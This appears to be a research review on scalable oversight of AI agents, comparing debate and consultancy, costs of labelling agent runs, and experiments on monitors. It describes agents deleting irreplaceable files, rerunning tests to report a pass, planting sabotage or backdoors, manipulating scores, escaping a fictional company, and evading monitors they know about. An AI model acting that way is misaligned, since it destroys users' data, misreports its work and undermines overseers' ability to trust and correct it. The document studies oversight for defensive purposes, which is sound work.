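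The request also doesn't specify how to do the job. The agent could correct the date parser, replace it with a standard library, or report that the test itself was wrong. Most question answering experiments offer one right answer and one wrong one, whereas two debaters defending different repairs might both be right. Hidden tests solve this problem for finished programs by accepting any program that passes, as in Elasky and colleagues' coding experiments, but most routes through a task have no such test. Lù and colleagues began with 850 candidate examples of success, each pairing a recording with its instruction, and excluded 327 because the team could not resolve reviewers' concerns. Judges can also be too strict. GPT-5.5, the best judge on the harder items, rejected 90 percent of the bad runs but also 28 percent of the good ones.

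### Any action can become a question

An advocate of question answering can reply to all of this that any proposed action can be rewritten as a yes-or-no question, "Should this be done?" On this view, if debate can find the right answer to hard questions, it can also answer that one, so overseeing agents needs no separate science.

The 2018 definition of debate supports this reply because it covered proposed actions as well as questions, with one debate per action. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, also applies debate to individual actions. It outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe, with debates on whether each step is "the right next action for answering this research question".

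Rewriting the action as a question preserves the structure of debate. Two debaters still oppose each other, the judge still gives a yes-or-no verdict, and researchers can still compare debate with consultancy if they have a label. This approach would work well on step 23. One debater says deleting the folder will speed up the tests. The other replies that the folder has no backup and that the tests pass without deleting it, only more slowly. A judge who knows little about programming could decide that the agent should leave the folder alone.

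Judging one action at a time has a weakness, though. Irving and colleagues found a related one in their own scheme, debate. Debate can check a long simulation by narrowing a disagreement to a single step, but only if each step has one correct result. If steps involve chance, a dishonest debater can choose results that are plausible individually but almost impossible together. Agents can exploit chance too, like the research agent that picks the most surprising of hundreds of statistics. If the date test passes at random half the time, an agent that reruns it up to five times has a 97 percent chance of seeing a pass to report, even though each rerun looks sensible.

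A judge may also be able to assess a whole run but not its parts. Irving and colleagues observed that an amateur can easily tell who won a game of Go but may not be able to tell which moves were mistakes, even after seeing the whole game. An overseer can ask a second question after the run: "Was this run acceptable?" That question could expose the reruns, but it comes too late to save the folder. Overseers of agents therefore need both questions, and a protocol that does well on one may do badly on the other.

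Buhl and colleagues' plan includes both, with debates about each action and a more extensive series of debates to check the agent's final research paper. They acknowledge that errors which are harmless alone but harmful together might still get through. To limit the damage, the agent works in an offline data centre that its developers reset after every job. The shop's agent has no such protection, because it works on the shop's real files.

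### What the user says, wants and would want on reflection

The words "should" and "acceptable" in both questions also call for a standard, which someone has to supply. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael considered the claim that truthfulness is "alignment-complete", meaning that anyone with a truthful model could ask it what the right thing to do is. Michael rejected the claim because it treats a modest proposition as a much stronger one. The modest proposition is that good oversight leads to whatever conclusion a dedicated, thoughtful person would reach. The stronger one is that it also yields true answers about what a particular person wants done, and Michael argued that nobody has a training signal for such answers.

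One of the two gaps Michael described is the specification gap, the difference between what a person says and what the person wants. An overseer who checks whether an agent followed its instructions sees only what the person said. Suppose the programmer needs the old order records for an audit next week and did not think to mention it. The debaters could tell the truth about every file in the project without knowing about the audit. They could correctly conclude that the request did not rule out deleting the records, even though the programmer would be furious to lose them.

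Michael saw several problems with solving this by letting the user judge the debates. Debaters would have to understand each user's values to know which arguments were relevant. Training at scale also requires a model that imitates the judge. One model might be enough for factual questions, because people can agree on common standards for what counts as true, but for preferences it would have to imitate many different people, including some unlike anyone in its training data.

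Michael's biggest worry was the idealization gap, the difference between what people think they want and what they would want on reflection. For example, the programmer might approve the deletion when asked and regret it a week later. The ideal judge would be a wiser version of the programmer, but no such person exists.

Early work on debate considered reflection. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) defined human values roughly as whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". OpenAI's summary of the paper, which has the same title, warned that people's answers about their values may be unreliable, and that judgments of how wrong an action is can depend on whether the question includes the word "morally". Michael objects that debate provides no way to make the correction.

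Supporters of debate partly concede this. The online summary of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* states that debate would solve outer alignment, the problem of giving a system the right training objective, if three conditions held. One condition is "good human input". For questions about what to do, this assumes someone has already closed both of Michael's gaps. Buhl and colleagues are more cautious in the full paper, where they exclude questions that involve value judgments and list the step from honest answers to aligned actions as an open problem.

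Debate can still help oversee agents despite this objection. Few people would want an agent to delete the only copy of a live system's passwords, and a judge can object to that without knowing the user's deeper values. An honest debater can also point out that the request is unclear and that the agent should ask before deleting anything. That would reveal the gap in the specification in time for the programmer to fix it. Debate helps less when the user would answer the agent's question wrongly.

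A move to agentic tasks also would not automatically test either gap. Michael's example of work that is hard to supervise, a long report on public policy, is also open to misunderstanding and regret. Question answering experiments avoid the problem because the dataset fixes both the question and the answer. An agentic experiment that scores runs against a written instruction avoids most of it too.

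### Specification sandwiching

Michael proposed an experiment aimed at the gaps themselves, called specification sandwiching. It would work roughly as follows.

1. A person starts with immediate preferences, which may differ from what the person would want on reflection.
2. The person writes a specification, which may not capture even those preferences.
3. An AI system helps the person work out what they want and how to express it.
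4. Researchers use a scalable oversight method to train a second system to follow the improved specification.

The shop's programmer might begin with the instruction "fix the failing test". After answering questions about the old records and what to do if the test is wrong, the programmer might revise it to "correct the date parser, leave all data alone, and tell me if the test is mistaken".

In ordinary sandwiching, experts who took no part in the exercise grade the result. Here, the person who went through the process looks back at the end and decides whether the new specification is better. An audience member asked how anyone would know that it was. Michael accepted that a system could manipulate a person into thinking so, and said researchers would have to work out when such a judgment can be trusted and use the process only under those conditions.

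That leaves the experiment without ground truth in the usual sense, because the label comes from the process being tested. For the specification gap, researchers could give a volunteer a private brief that describes what to want, then check whether the final specification matches it. This wouldn't work for the idealization gap, because nobody can write down in advance what the volunteer would conclude after reflection.

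## Answer keys and sample sizes for agents' work

There are two practical objections to moving oversight experiments to agentic tasks. The first is that researchers can score a judge only if they know the right verdict, and an agent's run doesn't come with one. Changing the scoring method doesn't remove this need. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes measuring how much more reward an agent earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one, which still requires knowing which answer is true. The second objection is that a long run costs more to produce and check than an answer to an exam question.

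Researchers can label a run in four main ways. The coding agent that repaired an online shop's date parser also deleted old order records at step 23, and nobody can restore them. To label that run, researchers could use automatic tests to check the parser, plant the deletion in the run themselves, ask experts to read all 60 steps, or wait to see whether anyone at the shop misses the records.

| Source of label | Main cost | What it can miss |
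|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Writing and checking the tests | Side effects, and correct repairs that the test writer did not expect |
| Planted faults | Building each faulty version | Kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant |
| Expert review | Hours of skilled work on every run | Steps that reviewers overlook or disagree about |
| Later outcomes | Waiting | Harm that nobody notices or traces to the agent |

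### Automatic tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks for agents. In each task, the agent gets a bug report from a real open-source project and writes a fix. Tests that the agent cannot see then check the fix. These tests come from the change that originally fixed the bug. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and dropping those with serious faults.

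OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8 percent they checked for features that the description did not mention. One task's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed.

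Models can also pass faulty tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be most common. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the full set, and there may be more faulty tests among the tasks that weren't audited. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimate that 23 percent of the full set has overly strict tests. They had a model loosen those tests and regraded 2,186 failed repairs by leading agents, and 61 percent passed. Some of the repairs that passed were probably wrong, because 29 percent of failed repairs also passed when the researchers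 forced the model to loosen tests that had no apparent fault.

Tests can also be too lenient. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for the same benchmark and rejected about one in five of the 11,041 repairs that had passed the original tests. In one task, 25 repairs had passed even though they would fail if a database password was a number instead of text. But stronger tests can again be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues found new tests tied to the original fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and had to revise or remove them.

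Tests of other kinds of agent have similar faults. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) mentions an airline customer service benchmark on which an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the original tasks.

In an oversight experiment, these faults would penalise a judge for approving a correct but unusual repair. They can also distort comparisons between protocols. Elasky and colleagues, who encountered faulty tests in BigCodeBench, argue that they hurt debate more than consultancy, because debate rewards the critic for pointing out any gap between the instructions and the tests.

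### Planted faults

Tests of the date parser would not reveal the deleted records. If researchers plant the deletion, they know the run is faulty and where the fault is, and they can reuse the label for every judge and protocol.

*Auditing Sabotage Bench*, published in April 2026, applies this method to research. It contains nine research codebases with planted faults that stand in for sabotage by an AI system, and it measures how well models and AI-assisted people detect the faults. Researchers have also run a debate experiment on it.

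The main weakness of planted faults is that they may not resemble the mistakes agents make on their own, as Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. A judge might learn to spot the experimenters' habits and still miss real sabotage.

The labels can be wrong too. A planted change may be harmless, so when Yu and colleagues generated faulty repairs automatically, they had three models vote on whether each one behaved differently from the correct repair. The supposedly clean version may also contain a fault that nobody planted, and a judge's correct report of that fault then counts as a false alarm under the answer key. Researchers still need an expert to examine an automated checker's reports to find out how many are valid.

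Planting faults is still the most practical way to label side effects like the deletion, because researchers don't have to rely on a reviewer to find the fault or wait for its consequences to emerge.

### Expert review and later outcomes

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how far expert judgment differs from automatic tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 repairs by AI agents to three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They didn't know which repairs came from AI. Even after adjusting for inconsistency among reviewers, METR found that about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

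The adjustment was large. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had merged and accepted only 68 percent of them, so expert review disagreed with the actual outcome on about a third. The maintainers may have disagreed partly because they lacked the projects' usual automatic checks, but METR also attributes some of the disagreement to personal judgment.

METR also had maintainers review 31 repairs that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. The maintainers found a valid repair for only one task. OpenAI's audit seems to disagree, perhaps because it examined tasks that a strong model kept failing and asked whether a repair worked. A maintainer may reject a working repair because the code is badly written. Researchers have to choose between these standards before they can label a run.

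Experts also find it harder to locate an error than to detect one. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six people checked 18 AI solutions to physics problems. Pairs of annotators agreed 93 percent of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86 percent on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43 percent on which step contained the first error. If this holds for agents, a label for a whole run will be more reliable than a label for a single step.

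Later outcomes avoid some of this subjectivity, since the shop either needs the records or doesn't. But the shop might not notice the loss until an audit, and by then nobody may connect it with the agent. Researchers also can't observe what a blocked action would have done, so they can't tell from outcomes alone whether the overseer was right.

### Question answering has bad answer keys too

Agents' work is hard to label, but that is a reason to stay with question answering only if the answer keys there are much better, and on hard questions they often aren't. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42 percent of them. Yeadon and colleagues closely checked 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had incorrect or physically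 impossible reference answers.

A correct answer key can still mislead when a model reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning. Elasky and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained such cases in mathematics by collecting olympiad problems released in the previous few months. The models still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. In one published example, the proposer assumed without proof that a particular sequence gave the largest possible value. The critic accepted this, and the final answer was correct. A judge who rejected the solution for its missing proof would have been marked wrong under the key, despite being right about the reasoning.

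Yeadon and colleagues measured how often solutions with correct answers contain false steps. Three models wrote 237 solutions to 79 physics questions. Of the 154 solutions that reached the correct answer, 24 contained a false step. Some of these errors may have been minor, because the researchers counted any false claim, even one in an approach the model later abandoned.

Eight models then looked for errors in the solutions, with and without the correct answer. Knowing the answer raised their average balanced accuracy from 64 to 80 percent, but there was no evidence that it helped them find errors in solutions whose final answer was correct. The models were partly checking the final answer instead of the reasoning. An experimenter who looked only at the overall score would think the models had become much better at following the reasoning.

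The shop's agent poses the same problem, since its patch is correct but one of the steps it took is not. Ground truth is therefore not generally easier to get for question answering than for agents' work. Question answering has the greatest advantage where the answer is easy to establish and the reasoning doesn't matter, as with questions about what happens in a story.

### How many items a comparison needs

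Suppose researchers expect judges to be right 75 percent of the time with consultancy and 85 percent with debate. If they use separate items for each protocol, the standard formula for the number of items per protocol is

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, *z*<sub>α/2</sub> is 1.96. For 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, *z*<sub>β</sub> is 0.84. This gives

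*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1875 + 0.1275) / 0.10² ≈ 247,

or about 250 items for each protocol. Telling 80 from 85 percent would take about 900. Michael and colleagues' comparison of human debate and consultancy, which also found a 10-point difference, used only 250 sessions in total.

Researchers can reduce the number of items they need by testing both protocols on the same ones. Suppose the debate verdict is right and the consultancy verdict wrong on 15 percent of items, and the reverse is true on 5 percent. Accuracy still differs by 10 points, but the whole experiment needs only about 155 items, compared with a total of about 500 if each protocol is tested on a separate set.

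Wrong labels increase the number of items needed. If 10 percent of labels are wrong at random, true accuracies of 75 and 85 percent will appear as 70 and 78 percent. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 470 items per protocol, nearly twice as many as with correct labels. Spending more on labels can therefore save money on runs. Extra runs won't help if the errors favour one protocol, as Elasky and colleagues believe they did on BigCodeBench.

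### Why many variants of a few codebases are not enough

The formula assumes that items are independent. Agentic benchmarks often break this assumption, because a realistic codebase takes a lot of work to prepare and researchers want to reuse it. A judge who understands one codebase well will probably do well on most of its variants, so each extra variant adds less information than a new codebase would.

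The design effect measures this loss. It equals 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per codebase and ρ is the correlation between results on variants of the same codebase. The effective sample size is the total number of items divided by the design effect. The table uses an illustrative ρ of 0.2.

| Codebases | Variants of each | Total items | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
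| 9 | 4 | 36 | 1.6 | 22.5 |
| 9 | 28 | 252 | 6.4 | 39 |
| 9 | 100 | 900 | 20.8 | 43 |
| 90 | 5 | 450 | 1.8 | 250 |

With nine codebases, as in Auditing Sabotage Bench, 252 items would provide about as much information as 39 independent ones. That is enough to detect a difference of about 27 points, such as 58 against 85 percent, but not a difference of 10 points. Adding more variants hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of codebases divided by ρ, or 45 here. Even if ρ were 0.05, the limit would be 180.

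The loss is smaller when both protocols judge the same variants. A hard codebase then lowers both scores, so the loss depends on how much the difference between the protocols varies across codebases. But nine codebases are still a small sample for predicting how a protocol will do on a tenth.

Question answering experiments can have the same problem when several questions share a story, and researchers do not always allow for it. Yeadon and colleagues had three solutions to each physics question, and they allowed for this by resampling questions instead of individual solutions to calculate their margins of error. METR resampled individual repairs, although its 296 AI repairs covered only 95 tasks, so its margins of error are probably too narrow.

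### What runs and reviews cost

The cost of a run depends mainly on the task. Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 runs, across nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each. On PaperBench, an agent has 12 hours and a graphics processor to try to replicate a machine learning paper from scratch. Each attempt with OpenAI's older o1 model cost about $400 in model fees, plus $66 for another model to grade it. At these prices, 250 runs would cost $460 on the leaderboard's average task and $116,500 on PaperBench.

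Researchers can use the same recorded runs to test every protocol, as long as the judge gives a verdict only at the end. If the judge can stop the agent partway through, the rest of the run depends on the verdict, so researchers need separate runs for each protocol.

Expert labels can cost far more than short runs. OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks took at least 828 individual reviews. If each review cost $100, having five engineers review each of 250 runs would cost $125,000. At the price Pang and colleagues paid, 250 QuALITY questions would cost $2,275.

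Agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next. Hugging Face estimates that repeating every test on the leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. It's also harder to save money by using fewer tasks. Researchers have cut the computation needed for some question answering benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agentic benchmarks, the best reduction is a factor of about 2 to 3.5.

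### Automation

Advocates of moving to agentic tasks can reply that AI systems are making labels cheaper. Work on checking tests provides good evidence for this. Aggarwal and Hu gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models classified the tests as too strict. This method caught 89 percent of the tasks whose tests human auditors had found too strict, and wrongly flagged 4 percent of those known to be sound. It needs only one call to each model per task.

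OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compared agents with engineers at finding broken benchmark tasks. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Agents that could inspect the code and run tests then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 27.4 percent of the benchmark as broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task identified 34.1 percent. The agents were worst at noticing lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4 percent of tasks and the agents in 4.1 percent. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, but concluded that such flaws are now easier to find.

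Automated checking has also improved for research, which is closer to the fuzzy tasks that interest oversight researchers. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested how well models detect errors in economics papers. The share of errors found by the best models rose from about 30 percent to 99 percent in the eighteen months to July 2026. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. However, the 99 percent applies to papers with a single error, and models found a smaller share when a paper had several. The models' confidence was also too unreliable to show which papers still needed a human reviewer.

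Writing new tests automatically remains difficult. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) examined tests written by coding agents, and the set that was best at detecting faulty repairs accepted only 50.2 percent of correct ones. Using that set as an answer key would mark about half of the correct repairs as wrong.

Automated labels can also make the judge in an oversight experiment look more accurate than it is. If the labelling model has the same blind spots as the judge, its labels will contain some of the same mistakes, and the judge's answers will be scored as correct in those cases. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving the labelling model more information and tools than the judge has, such as the full codebase and the ability to run tests, and by having experts check a random sample of its labels. Aggarwal and Hu measured their error rates against earlier human audits, which is largely why those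 rates are credible.

Runs are getting cheaper too, though not for the newest models. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that the cost of running a model with a given level of ability falls soon after that level is first reached, while thorough tests of the newest models may cost millions of dollars a year. Many oversight experiments need only an agent that is more capable than its judge, so researchers can use older, cheaper agents with still weaker judges. The cost of finding enough different codebases is harder to reduce. A model can cheaply produce a hundred variants of one codebase, but they add very little to the effective sample size.

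## What oversight experiments on agents have found

Several groups have run oversight experiments on agents, but very few have tried debate or consultancy. Most have tested other ways for a weaker overseer to check a stronger system, such as converting a run into facts that software can verify or making the agent more cautious after each mistake. Their results still give some idea of which findings from question answering also apply when the overseer judges an agent.

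### Four games between overseers and opponents

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how an overseer's chance of success changes as the system it oversees becomes more capable. Language models of different abilities played four games against each other, one as the overseer, called the Guard, and the other as its opponent, called the Houdini. The last column gives the estimated chance of successful oversight, in percent, when the Houdini scores 400 points higher than the Guard on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models.

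| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | What the Guard tries to do | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Eliminate villagers without being identified | Vote out the one hidden enemy | 13.5 |
| Debate | Win an argument for an assigned answer | Pick the right answer | 51.7 |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program that passes its tests | Flag the program | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | 9.4 |

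Only Mafia and Wargames involve a series of moves, and the moves in Wargames are role play. Each side lists five actions per simulated month, and a third model narrates what happens. After five months, the narrator decides whether the AI escaped.

Each model got a separate rating for each role in each game. If the Guard's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the Houdini's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the Guard's chance of winning is

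*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400)).

A Guard whose rating in a game is 400 points below its opponent's would win 1 time in 11. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' general ability. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but not better debaters. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis improved faster with general ability than Guards did. The more capable Houdinis wrote working backdoors more often, but they were no better at hiding them from the Guard.

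Debate's 51.7 percent means little, even though it is much higher than the other estimates, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other games, a player who moves at random almost never wins. The Debate game also used question answering datasets such as TruthfulQA and QuALITY, so its result does not measure how well debate works for overseeing agents.

The estimates assume a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model helps align a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a Guard has an even chance against a Houdini 400 points more capable, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. With one model in between, each of the two steps succeeds 76 percent of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 58 percent of the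 time. With two models in between, the chain's success rate falls to 56 percent. Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that gave the highest chance of success in each game.

These forecasts extend fitted lines and assume that ratings never level off. In the Backdoor Code games that the models played, even the strongest Houdinis hardly exceeded a 50 percent success rate against the weakest Guards, so the 10 percent forecast is much more pessimistic than the data behind it. A more dependable result is that which side has the advantage, overseer or opponent, depends on the game. As a model becomes more capable, it may improve much less at finding backdoors than at judging debates about facts.

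### Turning a run into facts

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, tested overseers on full records of what agents did. They argued that a language model can answer small factual questions about a run but often makes mistakes when combining many facts into one verdict. Their method uses software to combine the facts.

1. A language model breaks the user's request into small questions about the run, each of which needs only part of the record.
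2. Software reads facts such as prices and dates directly from the record, and the model answers the remaining questions.
3. The model writes the user's rules as formulas in Dafny, a programming language that supports mathematical proofs.
4. A program called Z3 checks whether the facts satisfy every formula.

In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris that costs at most $800 and, if it involves a flight, has a hotel stay starting on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The $750 total is within budget, but the run fails because the hotel stay starts a day early.

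The example also shows how the method can go wrong. The formula for the hotel only requires check-in to be no earlier than arrival, so a booking from 18 March would pass even though the user asked to check in on the day of arrival. Z3 proves that the facts satisfy the formulas, but it cannot check whether the formulas match the request. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most remaining errors come from the language model's translation of the request and its reading of the record.

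They took runs by seven agents from three benchmarks and compared their method with several ordinary model judges, including one that could write and run Python checks. The table shows accuracy in percent with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, averaged over the seven agents.

| Benchmark | Fault to detect | Plain judge | Judge with Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Unsafe use of tools | 59.9 | 66.4 | 76.2 |
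| VitaBench | Broken constraints in orders and bookings | 66.2 | 69.8 | 74.8 |
| Deceivers | Made-up results | 65.4 | 74.7 | 93.7 |

In a further test on Deceivers, the judges and agents were Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy for ordinary judges fell from 78–85 percent on the smallest agent to 62–71 percent on the largest. With FormalJudge, accuracy stayed between 91 and 96 percent, and even the smallest judge using it was more than 90 percent accurate on the largest agent. The researchers attribute this to the solver not being given the agent's explanations, which therefore cannot affect its output.

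The labels make these gains hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each assess every run three times, and used the majority verdict as the correct label. Claude therefore helped produce the labels used to score it as a judge. Even so, the plain Claude judge agreed with the panel on only about 60 percent of Agent-SafetyBench runs. Either the plain judge had poor instructions or the panel's verdicts were unstable, and in both cases the true gain could differ substantially from the measured one.

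Agents also used the results to correct themselves. When Claude Opus 4.5 retried the task with the formulas and a list of violations, its safety score rose from 70.7 to 99.8 percent in three rounds. Qwen-7B's score rose only from 30.8 to 49.4 percent. This works in a benchmark because the agent can start over, which the coding agent that deleted an online shop's order records could not do. FormalJudge would have caught that deletion only if the model had included a question about whether any files outside the repair had changed.

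### Giving a weak reviewer better evidence

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) studies a situation close to open consultancy. A coding agent submits a patch with a confident summary, and a weaker reviewer accepts it, rejects it or reports that it is uncertain. When an 8-billion-parameter reviewer was given only the patch, it accepted all nine patches in which the agent had left out a required behaviour. Omissions are hard to spot because a patch shows only what the agent changed.

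Giving the reviewer the raw record of the run does not necessarily help, since the reviewer still has to work out whether anything in it covers the missing behaviour. Results from the official tests did let a weak reviewer separate real defects from false alarms. The paper treats this result as an upper limit, because someone using a coding agent would not normally have a reliable test for what the agent forgot. It recommends running independent checks before the review.

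Comparing runs may also help. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) describes a benchmark called TRACE, on which the best model detected 63 percent of score manipulation when it could compare runs and 45 percent when it could not. Logs that the agent does not control may help too, because they are harder for it to alter than a misleading summary is to write. The same paper describes a system called BenchShield that reached 96 percent accuracy using evidence from the infrastructure on which the tests ran. The paper also finds that a more capable monitor is better at telling agents that manipulate their score from agents that fail honestly.

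*Hacking or Just Failing?* summarises red-teaming experiments in which the agent's awareness of the monitor reduced the monitor's reliability by more than extra information about the agent's tasks improved it. Weaker models could still monitor stronger agents when the researchers organised the monitoring in stages.

### Adjusting caution after each mistake

An overseer may also have to choose an action before anyone knows whether it is harmful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by Overman and Bayati, proposes a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight, which does not retrain the agent. The person responsible sets a target α, the acceptable average rate of harm, and the method adjusts λ, which controls how much the overseers' concerns count.

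1. The agent proposes several actions *a* and gives each a score *U*(*a*) for usefulness. One of them is a cautious default, *a*₀, such as doing nothing.
2. Several overseers score every action. An overseer can be a small language model, a simple rule or anything else that produces a number.
3. The method adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the default: Δ(*a*) = Σ|*q*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) − *q*<sub>i</sub>(*a*₀)|.
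4. It carries out the action with the highest value of *U*(*a*) − λΔ(*a*), and chooses the default if there is a tie.
5. It observes the loss ℓ, a number between 0 (no harm) and 1.
6. It changes λ to λ + η(ℓ − α), where η sets the size of the adjustment.

With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and one harmless action lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 harmless actions to undo the added caution from one harmful action. The formula in step 3 uses absolute differences, so an action also incurs a penalty when the overseers rate it higher than the default.

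Overman and Bayati prove that after *n* actions, the average loss is at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / *n*,

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a level of caution at which the agent always chooses the default. If λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 3 and η = 0.3, the average can exceed the target by at most 11/*n*, or 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions. The excess shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

The proof makes no assumption about the order or difficulty of the situations, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them. It does assume that the default never causes harm and that at least one overseer scores every other action differently from the default. The sets of possible situations and actions must be finite, and λ₀ must not exceed λ̄ + η. The method also has to observe the true loss after every action. If the loss is observed up to *D* steps late, the bound grows by *D*/*n*.

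The last assumption raises the answer-key problem again. Until someone at the online shop noticed that the records were gone, the method would treat the deletion as harmless and become less cautious. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that true labels are often sparse or come from another fallible judge. They also say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes because it controls only an average.

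The guarantee holds even if the overseers cannot distinguish harmful actions from useful ones, because the method can still meet its target by choosing the default more often. A test of the overseers therefore has to measure how much useful work the agent does at a given rate of harm.

Overman and Bayati tried the method on 300 coding tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each task, with low, medium and high effort. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the high-effort patch. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch in ten separate calls, using the patch and four randomly chosen files. The low-effort patch served as the default.

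The first three columns of figures below, in percent, come from the experiment. The last is a calculation of how many tasks random choice between the low-effort and high-effort patches would be expected to solve, with no overseers and the same rate of sabotage.

| Rule | Target | Sabotaged patches chosen | Tasks solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always low effort | – | 0.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
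| Calibrated oversight | 5 | 5.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Calibrated oversight | 10 | 9.7 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| Calibrated oversight | 20 | 17.0 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
| Calibrated oversight | 25 | 21.0 | 19.7 | 18.5 |
| Always high effort | – | 55.0 | 29.0 | 29.0 |

Sabotage stayed close to the target, as the theory predicts. But using the overseers' scores to choose patches gained at most about four tasks out of 300 over choosing at random. The experiment is good evidence that the controller works, but very weak evidence that Haiku could recognise Sonnet's sabotage. Always choosing the medium-effort patch, which was never sabotaged, might have been a stronger baseline than random choice, but the main results do not include it.

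The controller has an advantage when conditions change. When the chance of sabotage jumped from 20 to 80 percent partway through, the controller stayed within about 2 percentage points of its target, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold rose well above it. A random choice with fixed odds would also have missed the target.

In the coding experiment, there was one finished patch to judge per task. A second experiment used a text adventure in which an agent makes 100 consecutive choices, some of them unethical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent, and five Haiku overseers each watched for one kind of violation, such as dishonesty. Without oversight, the agent averaged 54.0 points with a violation rate of 21.5 percent. With a target rate of 15 percent, it averaged 55.5 points with a violation rate of 12.7 percent. Choosing randomly between the unconstrained agent's action and the safest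 action would have earned roughly 46 points at that violation rate, so the overseers seem to have helped. They did not help with a target of 5 percent, where the agent averaged 39.5 points. Each average comes from only ten runs.

Overman and Bayati's earlier oversight game, in which the agent decides when to ask for help, also produced a positive result with a very weak overseer. The agent moved around a grid with lava on its usual route. The overseer had no information about the goal and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After training, the agent asked for help near the lava, the overseer intervened, and the agent reached its goal without touching the lava. Overman and Bayati also trained two 30-billion-parameter models in the same roles on simulated tool-use tasks, and violations fell. Both results depend on an agent that learns to cooperate, so they are not evidence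 about an agent that tries to avoid oversight.

### Debate about sabotaged research

*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, a research note by Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (November 2026), is the most direct test of debate on the kind of work agents do. It tested whether debate helps a model judge tell sound research code from subtly sabotaged code, using the codebases in Auditing Sabotage Bench. But the judge examines only a codebase, not the trajectory of steps that produced it. Few if any published experiments compare debate with consultancy on complete runs.

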